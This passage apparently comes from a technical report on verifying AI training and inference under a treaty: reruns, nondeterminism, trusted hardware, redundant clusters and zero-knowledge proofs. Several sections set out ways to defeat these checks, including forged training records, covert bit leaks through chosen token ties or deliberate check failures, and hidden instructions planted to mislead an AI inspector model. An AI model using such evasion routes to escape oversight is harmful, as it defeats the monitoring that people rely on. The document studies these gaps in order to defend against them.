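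The results show clear differences between honest and forged records, but they do not establish how often a determined forger would go undetected. The largest model tested had a billion weights, a thousandth of the number in the example, though the effect was clearer in larger models. In the smallest Pythia model, the effect became faint towards the end of training, when the optimiser makes smaller adjustments. The two forgeries that involve joining runs came from earlier papers, and the researchers devised the other two. They tested the forgeries mostly one at a time and warn that a combination might defeat defences that work separately. They also warn that a Prover might disguise a large change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it declared. The method cannot detect small changes, such as training on a particular copyrighted book or adding a few examples that make the model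 misbehave on a secret signal.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Much training starts from an existing model. Fine-tuning, for example, trains a model further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. The starting weights of such a run are not random, so the Verifier cannot reproduce them from a seed. If the Verifier accepted these weights without checking them, the Prover could present the result of a secret run as its starting point. The Prover could also split one long run into several shorter ones, each below the treaty's limit, and report them as separate runs.

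Jia and colleagues require a chain of trust, in which the starting model and every model it came from, back to a random start, each need their own proof. The Verifier keeps a record of the models it has already checked, and can then add up the computation along the whole chain and compare the total with the limit. Each link adds another chance for an honest transcript to fail by accident. If an honest transcript passes 99 per cent of the time, a chain of five passes only 95 per cent. Models that outsiders have published without a transcript break the chain, so the parties would have to agree on how much computation to assume for them.

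Once the starting model is settled, a Prover can commit to fine-tuning on a fixed dataset in the same way as other training, as companies would under *ReplayAudit*. If the data arrive in stages, Choi and colleagues would calculate a new seed for each stage. This works as long as each stage contains too much data for the Prover to try every possible order.

Reinforcement learning is harder to confirm because the model trains on its own attempts at a task, which do not exist beforehand and depend on the weights at that moment. Both Shavit and Choi et al. say that their data commitments do not cover this case. A Prover could commit to the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds in advance, and then to the attempts after each round. But it could still generate several sets of attempts and keep the one that suited its purpose. To rule this out, a rerun would have to show that the declared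 weights and seeds produced those attempts.

The rerun would therefore have to generate the attempts again, which is most of the work, as well as repeat the changes to the weights. If the model searches the web or uses other outside services, the transcript would also need to include their replies, because these may have changed by the time of the rerun.

### What a correct rerun leaves open

Once a transcript has passed these tests, the Verifier can add up the run's operations, search the data for prohibited material, calculate how much of the training was reinforcement learning, or test the final model for dangerous abilities. Shavit suggests combining rules based on these checks. For example, a treaty might allow a large run on computer code only if the model scores below a set level on a hacking test.

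A matching rerun shows only that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next, not that they are what they appear to be. Suppose the training program reads a large file described as a table of settings, but the file contains part of a model that the Prover trained in secret. The rerun would read the same file and arrive at the same checkpoint. Jia and colleagues would accept only training methods from an agreed list, which makes such tricks harder but restricts developers who want to try new methods. Baker and colleagues say more research is needed on tests to detect code and data designed to fool partial reruns.

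The Prover could similarly deceive through its choice of training data. Fixing the data's order in advance prevents the Prover from tailoring a batch to the weights the model will have when it trains on that batch. Choi and colleagues note that this would not stop the Prover from using text that pushes a model in the same direction whatever its weights are, although nobody is known to have produced such text. A more ordinary problem is that producing the training text can itself take a great deal of computation. A Prover could secretly train a large model, have it write millions of worked solutions, and declare a smaller model trained on them. Every segment of the smaller run would pass, and its transcript would include none of the computation that went into the large model.

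A correct rerun also does not show that the chips did nothing else during the month. The Verifier receives the hashes as training proceeds, so their timing offers one clue. If checkpoints came every four minutes but rerunning a segment takes only two on an identical cluster, half of the time is unaccounted for. The Prover might blame slow storage or a faulty network, and the Verifier could not disprove that from the transcript alone.

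## Can a rerun reproduce the original numbers?

At the end of a rerun, the Verifier compares its numbers with the Prover's record. The two can differ slightly even when the Prover is honest, because the same program, with the same data and random seed, can give different results on different chips, and sometimes on the same chip at different times. Engineers call this nondeterminism. When a model answers customers' requests, published methods can remove the differences or keep them within measured limits, but the evidence that this is possible for large training runs is much weaker.

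### Rounding and the order of additions

A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of every addition. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds this to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a large model performs so many additions that some results are likely to differ when the order changes.

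Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication. Matrices are large tables of numbers, and each number in the product of two matrices is a sum of many smaller products. A chip divides these sums among its processing units and then combines the partial results. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that chips with different numbers of units or different amounts of fast memory divide the work differently. The division also depends on the kernels (small programs that each carry out a single operation on the chip) and on how many chips share the model.

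For models that serve customers, the largest cause of variation is batch size, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests varies. Many kernels split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the numbers computed for one request can depend on how many others are in its batch.

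In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion weights the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). The model always chose the most likely token, so none of the variation came from deliberate randomness.

### How small differences grow

Once a single token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how tiny rounding differences early in a model's reasoning can lead to a different chain of thought and sometimes a different conclusion. A Verifier can keep an early difference from affecting the rest of the comparison by feeding the recorded answer back into the model and checking, at each position, which token the model would have chosen next.

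In training, differences carry over from one step to the next. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings. The resulting weights grew further apart as training continued. Rerunning only short segments limits this growth, but the Verifier still has to decide how large a difference to accept.

### False accusations and room to cheat

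If the tolerance is too narrow, the Verifier will accuse honest operators, and the risk grows quickly with the number of segments it reruns, according to the sampling formula. If one honest segment in 1,000 fails by accident, a Verifier that reruns 300 segments has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. With 3,200 segments, the chance is 96 per cent. For the chance to be only 1 per cent with 3,200 segments, no more than about three honest segments in a million can fail.

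Requiring an exact match would be far too strict for ordinary language models. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) compared 250 honest answers from each of four models with a rerun that used the same random seed.

| Model | Tokens that differed | Answers with at least one difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% |
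| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that a small numerical change can switch a token to different weights and so cause a larger change in the result. They caution that four models are too few to establish this.

A wide tolerance lets a dishonest Prover alter the weights without being detected. In the previous section's example, the weights moved 10 units during a segment and the rerun ended 0.1 units from the saved checkpoint. If the Verifier accepts errors of that size, a Prover could push the weights 0.1 units in a direction of its choice in every segment. Over 10,000 segments, the pushes could add up to 1,000 units, as much as the movement in a hundred segments. Rounding errors in honest training mostly cancel out. If their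 directions were random, 10,000 errors of the same size would add up to only about 10 units.

The figure of 1,000 units is an upper limit, because later training would probably undo some of the pushes. Even so, according to Srivastava and colleagues, nondeterminism is one reason researchers were able to forge records in the original proof-of-learning scheme.

### Repeating the calculation exactly

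The most direct remedy is the exact rerun that Cankaya and colleagues propose for their gateway. The Verifier repeats the calculation on identical hardware, using the Prover's record of its settings and batches. Cankaya and colleagues report that many programs for serving models already give bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. Srivastava and colleagues also got identical weights each time they repeated a training run on the same type of GPU.

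Batches are the most awkward item to record because they can mix requests from many customers. In a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests in a batch can affect which weights process a token, so reproducing one customer's answer may require other customers' data.

Deterministic kernels can remove the effect of batch size by always dividing a sum in the same way, however many requests the server is processing. With such kernels, Thinking Machines Lab's test produced one answer instead of 80, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that a user posted on OpenAI's developer forum. The summary also says that the kernels slowed a task in one test from 26 seconds to 42, or about 60 per cent longer. LMSYS has since built on these kernels in SGLang, a program for serving models.

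The slowdown may be avoidable. Cankaya and colleagues write that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published deterministic kernels for the whole of DeepSeek-V4, a large mixture-of-experts model, "with supposedly minimal performance overhead". They take this as evidence that exact reproduction is possible in a large commercial service. The claim about DeepSeek-V4 comes from its developer, so a treaty Verifier would want to test it independently.

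Karvonen and colleagues point out that deterministic kernels guarantee identical results only if the model, the software and the type of chip all stay the same. A Verifier would therefore need a supply of the Prover's chips, which may be hard to get if the Prover designs its own. Cankaya and colleagues mention the alternative of imitating the chip in software, which would have to add and round numbers in the same order as the chip. Researchers have already written accurate software simulations of the matrix-multiplying circuits in Nvidia's chips, but extending these to a whole language model has only been proposed. The imitation would probably run much more slowly than the chip, which would limit how many reruns the Verifier could do.

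### Logging how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues found a way for two parties with different chips to arrive at the same weights. Both calculate with more digits than they need and round the result after each layer of the model. The differences between chips usually affect only the extra digits, which the rounding removes.

Rounding alone fails when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two permitted values. For example, the sum of 10.02, 13.162813 and 0.2 is very close to the midpoint between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers. A computer that adds them in 32 bits and then rounds to 16 gets either 23.391 or 23.375, depending on the order of the additions. The party that trains the model therefore logs whether it rounded each near-midpoint result up or down, and writes "ignore" for all others. If the checking party rounds one of the near-midpoint results the other way, it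 changes its result to match.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 23 million weights, from a random start, and by fine-tuning GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. Every pairing of the three GPU types produced identical weights, so a checker could compare hashes without allowing any tolerance. Rounding without the log did not keep the models identical, although the checker had to correct at most about 25 results per training step.

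In these tests, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and checking took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The slowdown could be much greater for a large model because the method used 64-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about 15 times more slowly than the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The logs are also large, at about 20 megabytes for a GPT-2 step of 512 tokens, or 40 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the log for the example treaty's trillion-weight model, which would train on about 1.7 trillion tokens, would be about 65 petabytes. The actual log would probably be larger, because a model of that size calculates far more intermediate results per token than GPT-2.

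The Prover might not have to store the whole log. If its own chips can repeat a segment exactly, it could recreate the log for only the segments the Verifier selects. Srivastava and colleagues did not test this. They did find that coarser rounding, to 27 bits or fewer, removed the need for corrections in both of their tasks, so a log may sometimes be unnecessary.

A dishonest trainer could try to influence the model by choosing which way to round results that fall near a midpoint. With *n* such results, it could choose among 2^*n* slightly different models. All of them would still come from the declared data and program, and Srivastava and colleagues think this leaves too little freedom to plant a particular hidden behaviour, though they leave a full analysis to future work.

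### Accepting small deviations in a model's answers

Statistical tests take another approach. They accept that results will vary and measure whether the variation looks honest. The method in *DiFR* relies on how serving software commonly picks a token at random. The model gives every possible token a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. A Verifier who knows the seed can generate the same random numbers and calculate, for each token in the record:

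gap = (*s*ᵥ + *T* × *g*ᵥ) − (*s*ₚ + *T* × *g*ₚ)

Here *s* is a token's score, *g* is its random number and *T* is the temperature, which controls how much randomness affects the choice of token. The subscript v marks the token with the highest total in the Verifier's rerun, and p marks the token that the Prover reported. The gap is zero if the two tokens are the same. Rounding could explain a small gap, but a large one is hard to explain that way. The Verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

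Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. They then tried to detect changes that a dishonest operator might make, allowing false alarms in 1 per cent of honest cases. With 300 tokens, the test identified almost every case in which the operator had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each. Under a treaty, a Prover could run a compressed version of the declared model and use the saved capacity for secret work. A smaller change, storing the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

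For this test, the operator only has to share its seeds and its method of choosing tokens. The Verifier can process a complete answer in one pass, three to five times as fast as generating it. But it needs a copy of the model's weights, so the check would have to happen somewhere the Prover considers safe.

Mixing hardware makes the test less sensitive. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest results from two generations of Nvidia chips, the A100 and H200, their standard test on the 30-billion-weight model could no longer reliably detect the two subtlest changes, one of which was a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Using the same chips and software on both sides solved the problem, and so did a different way of combining the gaps. They also found that results from one popular program for running models differed from another program's by as much as the 8-bit change did, and excluded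 the first program's results from the main analysis. The parties to a treaty would have to decide whether such a difference counts as honest.

Rinberg and colleagues, who study leaks of model weights, used a similar test to calculate how much hidden data an answer could still carry. If the test would accept only one token at some position, the Prover has no choice and can't hide any data there. Two acceptable tokens let it hide one bit, and in general the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of acceptable tokens.

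They found that their test left less than 0.5 per cent of the channel's full capacity for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A free choice among the model's 151,936 tokens conveys about 17 bits, and 0.5 per cent of that is roughly the 0.1 bits per token that Cankaya and colleagues use in their leakage estimate for the gateway.

The paper by Rinberg and colleagues gives the false-alarm rate for this protection as less than 1 per cent in the abstract but 0.01 per cent in the list of contributions. Cankaya and colleagues use the lower figure. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest that the server could reduce the leak further by using a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, to choose among tokens that are almost tied.

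Even a low error rate per token leads to false alarms over a long period. Rinberg and colleagues did not specify how to combine suspicious tokens over time, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried a version that raised an alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. Within 250 answers, it had flagged between 98 and 100 per cent of honest servers.

The paper's own method keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1. An answer with an unusually large gap multiplies the total by a number above 1, and any other answer multiplies it by a number below 1. The method sets these multipliers so that an honest server's total does not tend to grow. That total then has at most a one in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for errors in calibration, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. None of the 1,000 simulated honest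 records for each model set off the alarm.

This guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the kinds of request stay the same as during calibration. The method is also less sensitive, in exchange for fewer false alarms. On the two mixture-of-experts models, it missed nearly all of the best-disguised leaks, which carried up to 0.03 bits per token in one model and 0.046 in the other. The three studies of these statistical tests share an author, Keri Warr of Anthropic, and the first two share several more, so they do not independently confirm one another.

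### Training on thousands of chips

A large training run adds another source of variation, because the chips combine their gradients over the network at every step. The order in which the gradients are combined depends on how the operator has arranged the chips and on the communication software. Faults are frequent, and the operator may continue with a different arrangement after a fault. To make an exact rerun possible, the training transcript would have to record the arrangement for every segment.

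In principle, a Verifier with a few hundred chips could reproduce the work of ten thousand. Its software would calculate each original chip's share separately, then add the shares in the recorded order. This would require precise control over every operation, including those inside the communication software.

The example treaty's model is about 8,500 times larger than the version of GPT-2 that Srivastava and colleagues used in their experiments, and they left training on many connected chips to future work. Their main hardware comparisons, like those of Karvonen and colleagues, were between Nvidia chips. A Verifier checking work from another maker's chips would need new measurements of how much honest results differ.

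For reinforcement learning, the statistical tests could reduce the computation a rerun needs. If the transcript contains the model's attempts at each task, the Verifier can test them in one pass, as it would test answers to customers, instead of reproducing each one token by token. It can then use them to repeat the changes to the weights. The Prover would still have some freedom to choose between nearly tied tokens, and nobody has shown how much this would let it influence the final model.

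Where exact reproduction is impossible, the parties have to measure how much honest runs vary before they can agree on a tolerance. The Prover has a reason to exaggerate this variation, because a wider tolerance leaves more room for cheating later. It could do so by supplying unusually inconsistent machines or software for the measurements. The Verifier would therefore have to choose the machines at random from those in normal use and repeat the measurements whenever the Prover changes its hardware or software.

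## Where could a rerun take place without exposing the model?

A rerun needs the Prover's code, training data and checkpoints in readable form. For the 300 segments in the example treaty, the checkpoints alone come to about 6 petabytes, because each segment needs two checkpoints of 10 terabytes each, including optimiser state. These files have to go into computers that the Verifier trusts to give a correct answer and the Prover trusts to keep its secrets. The Prover can program any computers it supplies to approve everything, while computers supplied by the Verifier might secretly transmit the weights.

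Arms-control researchers faced a similar conflict when they looked for ways to examine nuclear warheads without revealing the design. MIRI's working draft describes a system called CIVET, which analysed radiation measurements with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. CIVET showed the inspectors only a pass or a fail. Repeating part of a training run takes fast, programmable machines, which are far too complex to inspect this way.

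Proposals for AI therefore rely on a building that both sides guard, security features in the chips, or a comparison between a machine that one side trusts and a machine that the other side trusts. Some components are already on sale, but no rival states are known to have combined them into a working evaluation environment.

### A data centre that both sides guard

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together, and use only for sensitive checks. The Prover would send it encrypted copies of the files the Verifier has challenged. Computers inside would decrypt the files, compare them with the Prover's earlier commitments, and run the checks. Both sides would see the results, and the centre would then delete the files. The Verifier could keep the content of some tests secret, but both sides would have to know the hardware and the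 rest of the software in detail.

Inspectors would examine the equipment when it was installed and whenever staff replaced a part, and would also make random visits. The seals and cameras described earlier are easier to manage in a small building where the machines rarely change than in a large training cluster.

In a stricter version, the Prover's own hardware would encrypt each newly trained model with two keys, one from each side. Neither side could read the model until it reached the neutral centre. Once the model had passed the checks, the Verifier would give its key to the Prover. The Prover could not use the model until then, so it would have a strong reason to clear up any doubts quickly. But if the treaty collapsed during a check, the Prover would have to train the model again.

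Cankaya, who wrote MIRI's draft, would instead put an evaluation environment inside each of the Prover's data centres, so that confidential files never leave, even in encrypted form. A rival that intercepted encrypted files could store them and try to break the encryption later. But an environment at every site gives a dishonest Verifier more places to attack. The draft leaves open which arrangement governments would consider safer. Either arrangement would need exceptional protection. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no civilian AI data centre was believed to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and that reaching this standard would take years.

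### Chips that attest to what they run

Guards can keep people away from the machines but can't see what the chips are doing, so Harack and colleagues would equip the neutral centre with chips that can show which program they are running. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip. When the machine starts, each piece of startup software checks the signature on the next piece before running it, a process called secure boot. The chip then hashes the program and signs the hash with its key. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can use this signed statement, called an attestation, to confirm that a genuine chip has loaded exactly that program.

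A trusted execution environment adds privacy. This protected part of a processor shields a program and its data from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software. Many ordinary processors and some leading AI chips already have one, and the industry sells it together with attestation as confidential computing. The Prover and the Verifier could both review the program for a rerun, confirm that the chip had loaded it, and feed in their private data, and only the result would come out. The same features on the Prover's training chips could also produce commitments to a run's code and data without a network tap.

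Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, calls these technologies a patchwork and proposes extending them to a whole data centre. The operator would combine attestations from individual devices with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check. Companies have commercial reasons to develop this, because it would also reassure customers and regulators. According to Aarne, it still needs engineering work and precise standards that an agreement could refer to.

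Trusted execution environments can be attacked, and Harack and colleagues note that the version on Nvidia's Hopper chips is not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Attestation also depends on the manufacturer, because a state that obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could make any machine appear to be running the agreed program. According to MIRI's draft, rival states are unlikely to trust a company to withstand foreign governments, let alone its own government.

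Some researchers propose adding a separate security module beside the AI chip. Ansari describes a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), which puts a small "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the chip. This processor monitors all instructions and data that enter or leave, and could, for example, count the chip's operations. The parties could base it on an open-source design that anyone can examine. Harack and colleagues point out that such an enclosure could also cover older chips that have no security features. For large models, they expect that one module would have to serve a whole pod of chips.

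An attacker who breaks the guarantee processor defeats the whole design, and Ansari found no published figure for how much it would slow the chip. Another proposal spreads the security functions over 10,000 small circuits on the chip itself. At up to 40,000 transistors each, these would take up about half a per cent of an H100, but no shared enclosure would protect them. The cheapest starting point would be the counters that H100s already contain to record their operations, but these are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari classes on-chip metering as plausible but without a working prototype, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with four more years before enough of the new chips are in use.

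### Rerunning a few layers at a time

Trusted execution environments usually have too little memory for a large model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works within this limit by rerunning only a few layers of a model at a time. Its system, AFTUNE, is for companies that pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see. A dishonest provider could skip part of the training, use a cheaper model, or plant hidden behaviour.

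AFTUNE divides a run into blocks, such as four layers over eight training steps. It records the results and corrections that pass between layers at the edges of each block, and the weights and optimiser state before and after each block. To save time, the GPU splits these records into small pieces and hashes many at once. The provider sends the client the hashes and keeps the records.

After training, the client chooses which blocks to check. An Intel processor loads each one into its trusted execution environment, compares the records with the hashes, and repeats the calculation, allowing for small rounding differences. Neighbouring blocks share the values at their edges, so checking one block also helps to check those next to it. The chain of blocks starts from the client's data and the original model, whose hash the provider must publish before it signs any fine-tuning contract.

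Jin and colleagues measured the costs on two language models and two image models, using 2,048 training examples and three block sizes for each.

| Model | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (language) | 11–28% | 179–304 gigabytes | 30–122 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B (language) | 18–36% | 131–201 gigabytes | 21–76 seconds |
| DINOv2-Giant (images) | 25–83% | 10–35 gigabytes | 9–74 seconds |
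| ViT-Large (images) | 26–71% | 2–7 gigabytes | 9–22 seconds |

Larger blocks slow the training less and need less storage, but each takes longer to check. The figures are for a simple optimiser. With AdamW, which keeps more internal state, the extra time for Llama at the middle block size rose from 21 to 33 per cent. Doing all the training inside a trusted execution environment adds far more time, and made ViT-Large take 31 times as long.

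At the middle block size, the Llama run took 76 seconds and was split into about 130 blocks, which took 48 seconds each to check. Checking them all in one trusted environment would take more than 100 minutes, though several environments could share the work. Most clients would check only a sample. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5 per cent of the blocks gives an 87 per cent chance of catching a provider that skipped a quarter of the training. If the provider altered a fifth of the weights at a single step, a client that checked 30 per cent of the blocks would have only about a 51 per cent chance of noticing.

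Rounding caused no serious problem for the training checks, because planting hidden behaviour required changes much larger than the rounding errors. It was a problem when Jin and colleagues applied the method to a model's answers, because in a common 16-bit number format, a change as small as the rounding error could alter the answer. They recommend using at least 32-bit numbers when checking answers.

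AFTUNE's threat model excludes attacks on the trusted environment itself, but a treaty could not exclude them. However, the block method does not depend on Intel's processors. The trusted environment in the tests had only 16 gigabytes of memory, so a state could in principle rerun the same blocks on modest computers it had made itself.

### Comparing machines that each side trusts separately

In Cankaya's design, neither side has to trust the other's chips. The evaluation environment contains three small clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Their hardware and software come from different suppliers, so a single flaw is less likely to affect them all. The environment has no network connection apart from a few controlled optical fibres, and guards or sensors watch it continuously. Cankaya would replace this environment with zero-knowledge proofs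 if those become practical.

Each cluster has two parts. The executor consists of fast commercial AI chips, which somebody may have rigged. The instructor is a small, simple computer that its owner has made and examined thoroughly. A challenge goes through six steps:

1. The Verifier's challenge enters over a one-way fibre. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has a receiver but no laser. The Prover uses optical splitters to watch for any light coming back.
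2. The Prover supplies the challenged files and the settings needed to repeat the computation. Splitters send the same copy to all three clusters.
3. Each instructor checks the files against the earlier hashes. It passes the inputs to its executor, but keeps back the result that the Prover recorded.
4. The executor reruns the computation and returns its own result, which the instructor compares with the Prover's.
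5. The three clusters compare their verdicts. Nothing leaves unless they agree.
6. The verdict leaves through a re-timer like the one in the gateway. The Prover's equipment sends it out afresh, in batches or at random times, while the Verifier's device checks for alterations.

The instructor withholds the recorded result because a rigged executor could otherwise return it and pass every check. With only the inputs, the executor has to do the computation to get the right answer. This lets a state use the fastest chips it can buy without trusting them.

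A Prover could rig its own cluster to approve everything, but the other two would still prevent a false approval. The Prover could only block the verdict, and the disagreement would start an investigation. The third cluster would help show which of the others was wrong. Cankaya proposes that each cluster reproduce the original calculation exactly, so that rounding differences don't cause false disputes.

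An instructor mostly hashes files, compares numbers and checks that both sides have signed the software. These tasks may be simple enough for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. MIRI's draft cites TrustGuard, a research project in which a small device checks a processor's results before they leave the machine. The logic of its prototype took only 3,543 lines of code. An instructor for training runs would handle much more data, but it could still be fast enough. Cankaya and colleagues think an inexpensive chip could hash 400 gigabits a second. At that rate, hashing both checkpoints of all 300 segments would take about a day and a half.

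Using three clusters triples the computation needed for a rerun. In the example, checking 300 segments would take 9 per cent of the original run's computation instead of 3. To finish in a month, each cluster would need about 300 H100s. That is much more hardware than the three server racks that MIRI's draft suggests might be enough for the whole environment. The clusters could be smaller if the Prover saved checkpoints more often.

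### What could still get out

In the evaluation environment, the Verifier's programmable computers work directly on weights, training data and customers' messages. The limit on leaks therefore has to be much stricter than at the Prover's own servers, where the Verifier can tolerate a few thousand bits a second. According to MIRI's draft, even a few bits leaked from the evaluation environment could matter. For example, a single bit could reveal whether a certain military unit uses the model.

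The verdict therefore contains as little information as possible. If nothing looks suspicious, it lists only the hashes it covers. Otherwise, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data, which both sides can then investigate.

If the Verifier's cluster were rigged, it could still send a message by disagreeing on purpose. An agreed limit on errors, as for the gateway, would not fully prevent this, because the choice of which checks fail carries information. If the parties tolerated three faults in 3,200 checks, the cluster could choose the three in more than five billion ways, which is enough to convey about 32 bits. Eight such rounds could convey a 256-bit encryption key. Handling the checks in a random order that the cluster cannot influence would not help, because it could still choose when to fail.

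It is harder to control what a verdict reveals when the check requires judgement. A computer can recalculate a checkpoint mechanically, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone design a weapon means reading it. MIRI's draft discusses using AI models as inspectors inside the environment. One protocol it cites, *Agentic Witnessing*, lets the inspecting model reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply reveals at most two bits, so a thousand replies could reveal up to 2,000. The Prover could also hide instructions in its files to mislead the inspecting model.

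Some practical questions have no agreed answer yet, such as who installs the three clusters and how to power them. The power supply matters because, according to Harack and colleagues, power readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal data that a GPU is processing. The environment is small enough to shield much more heavily than a whole data centre.

### Should rivals develop a chip that both can trust?

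All this equipment would be simpler if the two sides had one computer that both could trust. But Cankaya recommends that researchers make developing such processors and AI chips a much lower priority, because treaty electronics have the poor record described earlier and some alterations to a chip are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. A trustworthy processor would also need trustworthy parts around it, including the complex chips that turn light from a fibre into data. Cankaya wants a system that states could install in weeks or months on the AI chips they already have.

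Harack and colleagues agree with part of this. They see no obvious solution to the problems of adding new security mechanisms to AI chips, and expect that equipment outside the chip could be ready after as little as several months of concentrated work. But they want researchers to study whether rival states could manufacture chips together. Both sides would watch the production, so they would not have to rely on inspecting the finished chip. Harack and colleagues suggest using older factories, since sensors and many network devices do not need the most advanced technology. They regard joint production of leading chips as an open problem. American and Soviet teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War, which is a precedent for this kind of cooperation.

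The survey of verifiable chip manufacturing by Ilhan and colleagues reportedly found no single technique sufficient, which supports both positions. Combining several might work better but would add time and cost.

Unlike redundant clusters, trusted chips could report on a computation wherever it took place, including inside racks whose copper cables passive taps cannot reach. The Prover would also not have to load its secrets into a rival's machine. Ansari argues that the research is urgent because hardware controls are easiest to introduce while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. That period may end before the controls are ready.

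Cankaya's design also depends on trusted chips, though each side needs to trust only its own. MIRI's draft treats any chip as suspect unless the state relying on it made it domestically, and few states can make advanced processors. Splitting the instructor from the executor means that only one simple device has to be trusted, but a state without a chip industry would still have to get it from an ally. An instructor might be a good first product for a jointly run older factory. Nobody has yet shown that a device able to hash terabytes of data and check signed software can be simple enough for two rivals to trust.

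## Could a mathematical proof of training replace the rerun?

A rerun needs an evaluation environment because someone has to load the Prover's secrets into a machine in readable form. A zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else, would avoid this. The Prover would keep its weights and data on its own machines and send the Verifier a file, often only a few megabytes, that an ordinary computer could check. Researchers have produced such proofs for the training of small models and for the answers of medium-sized language models. Nobody can yet produce one for a complete run near the example treaty's limit.

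### Convincing someone without showing them

Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben takes one in each hand, hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and she would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers Ben is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

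Proofs about computation also rely on random questions, and answering these can take far less work than repeating the computation. Say the Prover claims that multiplying matrix *A* by matrix *B* gives matrix *C*. The Verifier picks a random list of numbers *r* and checks whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, a full multiplication takes a trillion small multiplications, while this check, called Freivalds' algorithm, takes about 300 million. A wrong *C* is very unlikely to pass if the Verifier draws *r* from a large enough range.

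The test does not hide the matrices, so a zero-knowledge system adds commitments. The Prover first commits to all its numbers, then shows that its answers agree with them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, a procedure that most systems for large models use. It reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a sum half as long, repeating until one term is left. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A hash function can supply the random questions, so the Prover can prepare the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

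A proof of training shows, roughly, that the Prover knows a dataset and a set of weights that match the commitments, and that running the declared program on that dataset produces those weights. If the proof covers every step, the Prover cannot splice in a secretly trained model at one point, a substitution that random reruns would probably miss. A forger would have to break the cryptography or find a mistake in the proof software.

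### Turning a training step into equations

Take a model with a single weight, 2, which makes predictions by multiplying its input by that weight. The input is 3 and the correct answer is 7. If the optimiser moves the weight by a tenth of the gradient, one training step consists of four equations:

- prediction: 2 × 3 = 6
- error: 6 − 7 = −1
- gradient: −1 × 3 = −3
- new weight: 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 2.3

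Cryptographers call such equations constraints. The Prover shows that it knows values that satisfy every constraint and match its commitments to the old weight, the data and the new weight, without revealing the values.

The equations have to use whole numbers, so existing systems multiply every fraction by a fixed factor and round it. With a factor of ten, 2.3 becomes 23. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, such as the remainders after division by a large prime number. Some functions in a neural network, such as exponentials, are awkward to build from additions and multiplications, so the parties agree on a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the Prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table.

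To cover a whole run, the Prover has to chain the proofs of its steps. The new weights of one step are the old weights of the next, so neighbouring proofs share a commitment to those weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Kaizen, in which each proof also shows that the proof of the preceding steps was valid. The Verifier therefore checks only the latest proof, which is 1.63 megabytes regardless of the number of steps or the size of the dataset. The Prover doesn't have to decide in advance how long it will train.

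### Costs of the systems built so far

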